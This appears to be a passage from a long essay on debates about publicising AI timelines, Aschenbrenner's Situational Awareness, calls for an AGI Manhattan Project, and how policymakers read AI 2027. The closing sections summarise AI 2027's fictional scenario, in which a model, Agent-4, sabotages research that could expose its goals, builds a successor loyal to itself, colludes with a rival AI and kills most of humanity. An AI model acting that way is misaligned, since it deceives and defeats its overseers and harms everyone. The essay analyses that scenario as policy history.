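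Another participant said that a warning that AGI may come soon gives builders little guidance unless it also names a neglected method as the reason, which would show them where to invest. He worried about naming a method only if it was obscure or the writer had new evidence for it. He was also concerned about a famous researcher or politician announcing that a focused project could build AGI now, since that might start an international race even without technical details.

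In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) asked readers not to spread her report in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main charts on Twitter, because her estimates were still changing, the report might contain errors, and it didn't represent the institutional view of her employer, Open Philanthropy. She didn't mention any danger that it would encourage anyone to build AI. Any forum reader could still open the folder that held the report, and by May 2021 she was explaining her model in a public interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

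The report compared the computing power needed to train a transformative AI system with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Its median estimate put such a system about thirty years away. Sharing the report more widely would therefore have given AI developers little reason to hurry, and might even have made them feel less urgency.

The limited circulation may still have had a drawback. According to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Open Philanthropy's staff said in private that Cotra's estimate represented the funder's outlook and that this outlook would affect MIRI's chances of getting a grant. This is one side's recollection, but if it is accurate, Open Philanthropy was already using the estimate to guide its funding while outsiders weren't supposed to treat it as the funder's view.

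### The case against keeping quiet

Many objections to secrecy came from people who agreed that AI was dangerous. Some complained on LessWrong that self-censorship was damaging their ability to think. Researchers can't work out how to make AI safe without discussing how AI works, and if they avoid every idea that might help a developer, they will also avoid some that would help with safety. People also drop lines of thought on apparently harmless subjects once they see them leading to something they aren't supposed to discuss. Soares had noticed the same problem at MIRI but concluded instead that researchers needed private places to talk.

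Sharing results only within a closed group helps only its members. Critics pointed out that most progress in machine learning since 2012 had come from a large and changing group of researchers, many of whom no committee would have picked in advance. If only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to see new results, most later contributors could never have entered the field. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that one central organisation could combine secrecy with collaboration if its members shared research freely with each other but not with outsiders, but criticises MIRI for falling short of this.

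Others thought that safety researchers overestimated how dangerous their ideas were. Ideas for improving AI are plentiful and most fail, so developers need to know which ones work. Learning this usually takes experiments or the endorsement of someone with a strong record. A safety researcher's untested suggestion is therefore much less useful to a company than the researcher may think. Researchers who overestimate the danger may also never discover their mistake, because nothing happens when they keep a harmless idea to themselves.

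Those who favored withholding ideas replied that "already known" is a matter of degree. Even if 85% of the people who could use an idea are paying attention to it, keeping that share from reaching 87% may still be worthwhile. They also thought that calling an idea frightening didn't make it safe to share, because people can learn from the label which ideas are powerful. This attention-hazard argument is logically sound, but it would count against almost any public discussion of AI, including the discussion a government needs before it can pass a law.

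The more people are close to having an idea, the less secrecy can delay it. In one forum debate, a participant contrasted Claude Shannon's theory of information, which seemed to surprise almost everybody in 1948, with the transistor, which several groups were close to inventing. Secrecy might have delayed Shannon's theory for years, though another participant doubted this, but it would have done little to delay the transistor. Automated AI research is much more like the transistor, because people who write and test AI programs are likely to wonder whether a program could do that work for them.

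### The decision to promote an essay about an "AI overhang"

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI described its language model GPT-3, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones asked in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* whether companies could already build something far more powerful. He used "overhang" to mean a period in which people have the means to build transformative AI but haven't realised that they do.

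He argued that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could each afford a project a hundred times larger than GPT-3. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, while the three companies together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. In his view, their executives only had to stop treating language models as "cutesy blue-sky research" and ask how soon the models would be profitable. He expected the larger projects within months.

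*Are we in an AI overhang?* is the strongest candidate for an attention hazard among the forum essays of the period. It told rich companies that they were overlooking an opportunity they could afford, though it contained no secret technique. In the comments, a reader asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, hadn't already trained such a large model. Another replied that Google's two main AI groups didn't believe greater size would lead to general intelligence. He thought OpenAI's competitors had the money and could get the knowledge, but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

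One of LessWrong's moderators decided to promote the essay, which mainly meant sending it to more readers who cared about safety. The essay's author asked what had convinced the moderator that it wasn't an information hazard. The moderator gave several reasons:

- Many people in machine learning already held this view, so one more essay would change few minds. A clear account could still help people coordinate, because each would know that the others had read it.
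- The essay put more emphasis on safety than the next one on the subject probably would.
- It had already found a large audience elsewhere, so declining to promote it would mostly keep it from the people most concerned about the danger.

The last reason is good, but it justifies only the promotion. The author had already made the essay public, so the moderator was only deciding whether it should be read slightly more widely. The claim about safety seems generous, since nearly all of the essay is about budgets, chips and data. The first reason also fits badly with the comment about Google. If Google's leaders really were unconvinced, the average researcher's beliefs mattered little, because persuading one or two executives could have released a billion dollars.

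Later events suggest that the essay did little harm. PaLM, Google's largest language model in April 2022, used roughly eight times as much computing power as GPT-3. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used nearly seventy times as much, by outside estimates. So the hundredfold jump that Jones expected within months had not quite happened more than two and a half years later. Google did become much more interested in large models in that time, but its researchers could see what GPT-3 could do without reading the essay.

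### Why researchers began to publish

In her December 2022 essay on slowing AI, Grace complained that people who thought AI might kill everyone had spent years discussing how to build it safely but had seldom discussed not building it. Most of her proposals required talking to outsiders. In response to the fear that this would start a race, she argued that a country gains nothing by being first to build a technology that is likely to kill whoever builds it, so anyone who fully understands the danger has no reason to join the race.

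A month later, in the Cold Takes essay that described the friend who hears only about AI's power, Karnofsky tried to work out which messages would give readers that understanding. He contrasted a "competition frame", in which the main question is who builds powerful AI first, with a "caution frame", in which everyone may lose. He wanted readers to understand the problem well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, and he didn't want people to spread simplified slogans.

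| Message | Effect that Karnofsky expected |
| --- | --- |
| Very powerful AI may come soon | Readers may want to build it before others do |
| AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how | Readers may infer that it is powerful, or relax too early when visible problems disappear |
| AI could turn on the people who build it | Readers have a reason to move slowly and cooperate |
| AI could behave well in tests and badly later | Readers ask harder questions about evidence that it is safe |
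| Developers should demonstrate safety before releasing a system | Readers put pressure on companies to meet a standard |

Warnings about automated AI research are hard to fit to this advice because their central claim, that AI could become powerful very quickly, belongs in the first row. A writer can include all five messages in an essay, but a journalist or an official preparing a one-page summary will probably start with the first. Karnofsky had no experimental evidence that the better messages lead to better behaviour. His advice is still more practical than silence, because it gives people who have already decided to speak a way to reduce the harm.

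Also in 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a long report on how fast AI might improve once it could do much of the work of AI research. His median estimate was about three years between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. Open Philanthropy had been commissioning such studies to guide its grants. Unlike a general warning, the report included a mathematical model, with an online version that let readers change the assumptions. This made it more useful to anyone preparing for a fast transition or hoping to profit from one.

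MIRI changed its approach most sharply. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in *Time* magazine. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. Soares and Yudkowsky then published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025.

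In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience and hoped to also reach some of their advisers, especially those with national security experience. These were the readers who worried Karnofsky most. MIRI's message may be less likely than most to tempt them to pursue superhuman AI, since MIRI argues that any country that builds it with present methods will die along with its enemies. But an official can accept that such AI would be extremely powerful while rejecting the claim that nobody could control it. MIRI evidently decided that the risk was worth taking because it thought the alternative was near-certain disaster.

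### Forethought's case for preparing early

In March 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had already brought the subject to a large audience, and the scenario *AI 2027* followed a month later. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that even well-behaved AI would leave people with too many hard decisions to make in too little time. They objected to the common view that everything depends on whether people can align AI, which means giving it the goals people intend.

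Their calculation starts with the world's research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated that each year companies had about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI, and that efficiency improvements let the same computing power do about ten times as much work. Together these trends multiply AI's potential research effort by 25 each year. If they continue, then a year after AI and human researchers each contribute one unit of effort, AI will contribute 25 units and humans 1.04, so the total will have risen about thirteenfold.

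Progress wouldn't rise by as much, because experiments take time and some fields need expensive equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought a century's worth of technological progress would probably happen in less than a decade. They illustrated this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

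This gave them a specific reason to publish. Institutions can't learn by trial and error at such a speed, so some agreements have to exist before the explosion begins. They listed raising awareness as a useful thing to do now, since leaders who already understood the subject would need less time when a decision became urgent, and secrecy would keep leaders from learning about it in advance.

Their introduction presents awareness only as a benefit and doesn't caution that some readers might respond by hurrying. They feared that whoever controlled superintelligence could seize power, and they wanted to spread access to advanced AI. To prevent a dangerous concentration of power, they also recommended distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. A government could easily read that as advice to build more data centres before its rivals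 do. In a companion paper that month, Daniel Eth and Davidson, who had moved to Forethought, argued that better software alone might be enough to sustain an explosion, even if companies got no more chips. That argument matters for safety, but it would also interest a company that couldn't buy more chips.

### Did secrecy delay anything?

No technical advance is publicly known to have come later because MIRI or Conjecture kept something secret. This is only limited evidence that their secrecy had no effect, because outsiders can't know what was successfully kept secret. Conjecture's files, for example, may have contained a useful training method that nobody else had thought of.

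In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the research programme begun in 2017, the main subject of its secrecy, had largely failed and that it was looking for other approaches. It had never expected its software to compete with ordinary machine learning. The secrecy is therefore unlikely to have kept a major advance from OpenAI or Google. If it delayed anything, it was probably criticism that might have exposed the programme's failure sooner.

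OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model, is a better-documented case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, described the method and published examples of its writing, but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Six months later, two recent computer-science graduates had trained and released a copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published the original in November. An unannounced model would presumably have stayed secret for longer, but once people know that something works and roughly how, withholding the finished product delays them only briefly.

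If discussion of timelines encouraged scaling research, as was claimed on the forum, even a weak influence could matter, because OpenAI's large models changed the industry. But researchers at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had already found in 2017 that the errors of neural networks fall predictably as the training data grow. They needed no forum debate about AGI to look for this, since a company that trains large models wants to know how much additional data will improve them. Silence on LessWrong might have delayed OpenAI's bet on scaling by some months, but it's hard to argue that it would have delayed it by years.

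### What the silence cost in preparation

The harm that concern about information hazards did to policy is also hard to measure, partly because researchers had other reasons for staying out of politics. MIRI thought it was better at research, and many academics feared that talk of superhuman machines would make them look foolish.

Still, secrecy makes it harder to argue for a law, because an adviser who can't describe a danger has to ask officials to trust her. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes this problem in work on biological weapons within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of AI safety. People there could hardly compare the danger from engineered diseases with the danger from AI, because a proper comparison required details they weren't supposed to discuss. Policy advice then rests on deference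 to senior people who have seen those details. AI policy has the same problem if warnings about acceleration circulate only among friends.

The European Union's AI Act shows an advantage of arguing in public. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, although GPT-3 was almost a year old. The Future of Life Institute publicly lobbied for such rules, and the final law of 2024 included them. The institute was not solely responsible, since ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to the subject by then. But it had made the argument to legislators before most of them had seen such a system, which a group committed to silence could not have done.

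Earlier warnings might have had little effect before ChatGPT made the technology visible. A reasonable guess is that more open discussion from 2018 would have given governments one or two more years of serious preparation, mainly because officials and draft rules would have been ready when the public became interested. The delay from silence was probably only months, if there was any. If both guesses are roughly right, safety researchers were wise to start discussing acceleration publicly, though they still had good reason to keep new training methods to themselves.

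## 2024: Situational Awareness and the call for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the American government to understand the intelligence explosion so that the United States would reach it first, whereas MIRI wanted governments to understand it so that they would prevent it. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and that the government would take charge soon afterwards. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Some readers credit the essays with the recommendation. The timing is consistent with that, but the other evidence for a link is weak.

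Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI before the company fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak of sensitive information. He was starting an investment fund focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in the future he described.

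### From trend lines to an intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and that better algorithms were adding as much again. Together, these rounded rates imply a 10,000-fold gain over four years, but he projected about 100,000-fold for the four years after GPT-4, which assumes somewhat faster growth. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", which includes giving models tools and turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks.

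Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. He called it "strikingly plausible" that another jump of that size by 2027 could produce a model able to do the job of an AI researcher. But his trend lines mostly measure what goes into a model. The school ages describe its abilities only loosely, as he admitted, and the lines don't show at what point a model can run a research project by itself.

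The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with Good's 1965 passage but omits his condition that the machine be docile. Aschenbrenner then calculated how much research the new models could do. He expected companies to have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027 and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens, or word fragments, a minute. On those assumptions, the chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, while a leading laboratory employed a few hundred people.

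Aschenbrenner estimated that research effort would increase about a millionfold but that progress would speed up only tenfold, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

Aschenbrenner expected a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress only tenfold because of bottlenecks, mainly the computing power needed for experiments. Automated researchers would have no more of it than human researchers, so they would have to use it better. His colleagues told him that avoiding bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the valuable ones could save a factor of three to ten on most projects. Those savings alone would barely reach tenfold, so he relied on better intuition and smaller experiments for the rest. He also thought that the last tenth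 of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which would delay the intelligence explosion by a couple of years.

Aschenbrenner credited his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the best counterargument. If more researchers would speed up progress so much, why do the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to the leading laboratories' progress? One answer is that academics lack the laboratories' code and computers. That answer only partly supports Aschenbrenner's case, because the automated researchers he envisions would have the code but would still have to share the computers.

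### Where the forecast becomes advice

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to produce decades of advances in military technology within a few years. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that even a few months might be enough.

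He therefore predicted that the government would step in. In *IV. The Project*, officials in Washington become frightened in 2026 or 2027, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The companies might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and he didn't expect the government to literally nationalise them.

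Twice in that chapter he said that his main claim was descriptive, but in the same chapter he called the project the only sane option and wrote that "earlier seems better". The forecasts and the advice are easier to judge separately:

| Subject | What he predicted | What he recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | Models can do an AI researcher's job by about 2027 | Protect the laboratories' secrets from theft |
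| American government | It runs an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Start sooner, with a clear chain of command |
| China | It makes an extraordinary effort once it takes AGI seriously | Win, and build the largest data centres in the United States |
| Arms control | A treaty fails while the race is close | Offer China a deal once American victory is certain |

Someone could accept every forecast in the table and still reject the advice. If a government project is inevitable, starting earlier would give officials more time to prepare, as Aschenbrenner argued, but it might also bring forward China's effort. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to take notice when it saw enormous data centres and valuations in the United States, and an American crash programme would be at least as hard to miss. He wrote that he didn't know the party's intentions, but that the United States should assume it would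 face a full Chinese effort. This assumption may be prudent for military planning, but it isn't evidence that such an effort existed.

He also argued for racing on safety grounds. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months making its systems safe, while one with a two-month lead would have no time to spare. The 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a similar result, since the size of the lead limits how much safety the leader can choose. But an American sprint lengthens the lead only if China doesn't sprint in response.

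Aschenbrenner must have known the worry that a warning could start a race, since he thanked Carl Shulman, who co-authored that model, and Holden Karnofsky, who had written about this danger in 2023, for discussions. He said that proposals for a pause were naive and ignored the threat from authoritarian states. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he called his position "AGI realism". Its tenets were that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up".

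### The recommendation of November 2024

The essays spread quickly. On 23 June 2024, Axios listed ten takeaways for a general audience in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. It cautioned that Aschenbrenner relied on a lot of speculation but called his work a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. In September, Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, recommended the essays on X. An anonymous post, *Antidote to situational awareness*, mentions her endorsement and claims that the essays deeply influenced the national security establishment and the second Trump administration. Her post shows that the forecast had reached someone close to a future president, but not that he or his officials acted on it.

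The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) on 19 November. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, and its members can advise but can't spend money. Their first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They also recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which defence orders suppliers must fill first. All twelve members approved the report.

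The commission's evidence about China was much less dramatic. It found that China was investing heavily in AI for economic growth and for military uses such as autonomous vehicles and decision-making, but with "mixed success". The United States led in AI models and total computing power, and it and its allies had the advantage in advanced chips. The summary's findings on AI mention many Chinese efforts to develop advanced models, some led by the government, but no Chinese programme to build AGI. A country can still want to stay ahead of a rival that isn't yet racing, but the argument for racing then has to rest on what AGI would do for whoever gets it.

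Neither the recommendation nor those findings mention Aschenbrenner, automated AI research or an intelligence explosion. The commission's hearing on emerging technologies took place in February 2024, four months before he published. A witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, submitted testimony titled *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, which dealt with Chinese investment in AI and President Biden's 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese technology. But the report covers events up to 11 October, so the commissioners could have read the essays before finishing it.

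The commissioners' public explanations emphasised competition. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reported that Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, had cited China's rapid progress and a possible shift in global power. He suggested easing data centre regulation. Axios (2025) interviewed two other commissioners about the idea in February and described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China.

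### Who was manufacturing the race?

On the day the report appeared, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused the commission of urging a militarised race on "threadbare evidence" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He also passed on a remark that it was telling the commissioners hadn't called for an Apollo Project. The Apollo programme was also a race, but to land on the Moon, whereas the Manhattan Project produced a weapon that the United States used within weeks of the first test.

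Lovely's criticism of the evidence is fair, at least on Chinese plans for AGI. But "manufacturing" is too strong if it means that the commission invented the rivalry. The two countries were already competing over chips and AI, and the commission then named AGI as the goal.

A related criticism of the essays themselves, *Against Aschenbrenner*, draws on securitisation theory, which studies how people justify exceptional measures by presenting an issue as a matter of survival. It applies the scholar Sears's work on why great powers fail to deal with threats to all of humanity. On this account, they tend to fail when leaders describe the danger mainly as a threat to their own nation, which is how Aschenbrenner described it. The post also faults him for giving too little attention to a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

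Aschenbrenner did discuss dangers to everyone, including AI that nobody can control. But he treated an American lead as the main hope of avoiding them, so his advice still depends on seeing AI as a competition between nations. An official who accepted that advice would have little reason to try cooperation until the United States was clearly ahead.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) granted much of Aschenbrenner's view for the sake of argument, assuming that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They concluded that racing was self-defeating because it would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. The risk of war would rise because a state that believes a rival's success would leave it helpless has a strong reason to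 attack before the rival succeeds.

They called the situation a trust dilemma and denied that it was a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. These are the values to the United States of the four possible outcomes:

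| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

If American leaders think there is a 60% chance that China will hold back, holding back is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to them and racing is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so they hold back. If they think the chance is 40%, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing is worth 1.8, so they race. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, making it better than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however likely they thought China was to hold back.

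*Situational Awareness* could push leaders in either direction in this example. Leaders who came to believe that China would certainly race would trust China less and be more likely to race themselves. Leaders who took the risk of losing control seriously would put a lower value on winning alone. If that value fell from 3 to 2, racing would be worth only 1.4 at 40% trust, and the leaders would hold back after all.

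Much of the disagreement is therefore about how safe it would be to win. Aschenbrenner thought the risks of losing control were real but "manageable", given a healthy lead. If he was right, winning alone might well be worth 5. Katzke and Futerman's case is stronger if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, as MIRI believed.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that cooperation was achievable, but Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would collapse because a state that secretly started a crash programme could gain a decisive lead in months. He contrasted this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so that neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. His objection is serious if the intelligence explosion is fast and easy to hide, but much weaker if the work needs data centres so large that other countries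 can see and count them.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the head of an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the head of an AI data company, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could use covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argued that it already described the position of the leading AI powers. On this view, an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke attacks that prevented it from succeeding.

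Aschenbrenner had anticipated sabotage, writing that rivals would have great incentives to strike first and might try to disable each other's computer clusters before one of them pulled permanently ahead. But he hoped that once the United States was certain to win, China would recognize this and accept a deal. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the losing side to act before then. Their prediction seems better if the losing side believes defeat would be total, since it would have little to gain by waiting for terms.

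One problem with MAIM is that a threat deters only if each side can tell when the other has crossed the line, and software improvements are much harder to see from outside than a missile test. In 2025 David Abecassis of MIRI published a list of changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites him among those with different views of the proposal. It also warns that an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips come from.

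All three men supported competing with China. Eric Schmidt had chaired a national commission that in 2021 urged the government to spend far more on AI to stay ahead of China, and *Superintelligence Strategy* includes a programme for strengthening the economy and the armed forces with AI. They also took the forecast of superintelligence seriously, but they rejected a Manhattan Project because they objected to a bid for monopoly.

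Aschenbrenner doesn't seem to have answered any of these critics at length. His best available replies are in the essays, above all the argument that treaties are unstable.

### How much did the essays change?

No memo or interview comparable to al-Zawahiri's letter shows that *Situational Awareness* prompted the commission. The idea of a Manhattan Project for AI also predates the essays. Altman proposed one to Musk in 2015, and according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a government project for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream. A commissioner who advised Palantir's chief executive could have heard the idea from many sources.

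American policy was moving in the same direction before June 2024. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Biden restricted exports of AI chips to China the next month. In October 2023 he ordered his staff to prepare a national security memorandum on AI, which he signed a year later. Aschenbrenner called the export controls prescient. Without him, the commission would almost certainly still have recommended a more aggressive AI policy towards China, though it might not have made AGI the target and might have chosen a less warlike comparison.

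Washington was already trying to stay ahead of China, so the essays' advice to do so added little. Their forecast that AI might match human researchers within three years added more. An official who already wanted the largest possible lead in AI, and came to believe that AI would soon be the most powerful weapon in history, could work out the case for a crash programme without Aschenbrenner's help. Publishing the forecast without the call to race could therefore still encourage a race. However, the most distinctive part of the forecast, the intelligence explosion that follows once AI does AI research, had no visible effect on the commission's recommendation.

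The recommendation also had little practical effect. Congress didn't create the programme in the following year, and the closest official successor, the Genesis Mission of November 2025, was a presidential initiative to use AI in science. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, but the press had reported an earlier version in March 2024, before the essays were published. This outcome fits Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb, in which Szilárd's alarm achieved little until most of the relevant scientists were convinced that a bomb was possible. If AGI follows the same path, governments will respond more to laboratory results than to essays.

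The restraint the essays produced is just as hard to measure. Aschenbrenner argued forcefully for better security at AI companies, which could slow the spread of dangerous systems, but other researchers were already arguing for it. He and the commission also gave critics a specific proposal to argue against. Within four months of the commission's recommendation, two detailed cases against a race for superintelligence appeared, one of them co-written by a former chief executive of Google. These arguments might make a future government more careful.

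The greatest harm would have been to persuade China to start its own crash programme. Some Chinese companies, notably DeepSeek, already said they wanted to build AGI, and a secret state programme would be hard for outsiders to detect. But *Two Loops*, a research paper published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in March 2026, describes a different Chinese strategy. It repeats the commission's definition of AGI but focuses on how China spreads open AI models through its factories and collects the data they generate. The paper warns that limiting China's access to computing power for training may not stop this strategy, and a faster American race to AGI wouldn't obviously stop it either.

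## 2025: how policymakers read AI 2027

On 3 April 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, five authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity. Like Aschenbrenner, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and thought that AI might automate AI research by about 2027. Aschenbrenner had urged the United States to win the AI race, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were only predicting a race. Seven weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read their work.

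Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He had written internal reports at the company about how a race for AGI might unfold. His co-authors on AI 2027 included Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, and Thomas Larsen, who had run a group that advised policymakers in both parties, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes. Scott Alexander, who in 2015 had criticised OpenAI's plan to share its AI, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

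### How the fictional company speeds up its research

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that can do AI research because it wants to beat its American competitors and China. Each model helps build the next. Kokotajlo and his co-authors use a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up the company's algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

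| Date in the story | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Write code under close supervision | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Design and run experiments almost as well as the best humans | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do all the coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with a few people still adding ideas | 10 |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any human | 50 |

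In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027. AI 2027 gives wide margins of error for the stages after coding is fully automated, and estimates that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

The multipliers are much smaller than the amount of AI labour might suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal. A shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast. AI 2027 also assumes that only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and that the other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace. A multiplier of 10 for algorithms therefore makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast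 as normal (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1).

High multipliers can't last indefinitely either. Suppose the cost of training a given model normally halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. If physical limits allow only ten more halvings, that kind of progress would stop after about five weeks.

AI 2027 dates each stage by estimating how long people alone would take to reach it and dividing that time by the expected speed-up from AI. If human researchers would need five years for a step and AI makes them ten times faster, the step takes six months. Both estimates are largely guesses, since nobody has observed a company whose research runs without people.

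The AI 2027 team had better data for the date when AI would take over coding. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024, and every four months after that. If the doubling kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person years. But small changes in the assumed acceleration change that date by a lot. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Lifland acknowledges that critics found real problems in the timelines model. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median date for automated coding by a year and a half.

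The title also gave many readers the wrong impression of how confident the authors were. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when they published, and he later moved it to about 2030. Lifland told AXRP that people had focused on the date more than the team expected, though he thought many were right to conclude that AGI could come quickly.

### A theft and two votes

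In AI 2027's scenario for February 2027, OpenBrain shows its latest model to American officials, and China steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves take about 4% of the file from each of roughly 25 servers and finish in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces near Taiwan.

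By September OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their new model, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that might expose its real goals. They want to shut it down, but the company's leaders hesitate because their Chinese rival is only two months behind and a unilateral pause "could hand the AI lead to China". Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company.

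In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. China, three months behind and afraid of its own AI, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he refuses the treaty. The two countries' AIs later arrange a peace treaty that serves only the AIs, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

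In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, public pressure and its own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside experts, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read, and it loses its lead as a result. The president then takes computing power from other American companies, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%, and chooses a strategy of "We win, they lose." A treaty comes only in July 2028, after the American AI has become superintelligent and the company has, with some luck, given it the intended goals.

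Even the hopeful ending is therefore mostly a race. The AI 2027 team also tried to write a longer slowdown, in case two or three months of extra safety work weren't enough, but Lifland says they couldn't make the international politics realistic. The forecast may be accurate without one, but it left government readers with two stories in which the United States keeps trying to beat China and none in which the countries stop together in time.

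### Denying a self-fulfilling prophecy

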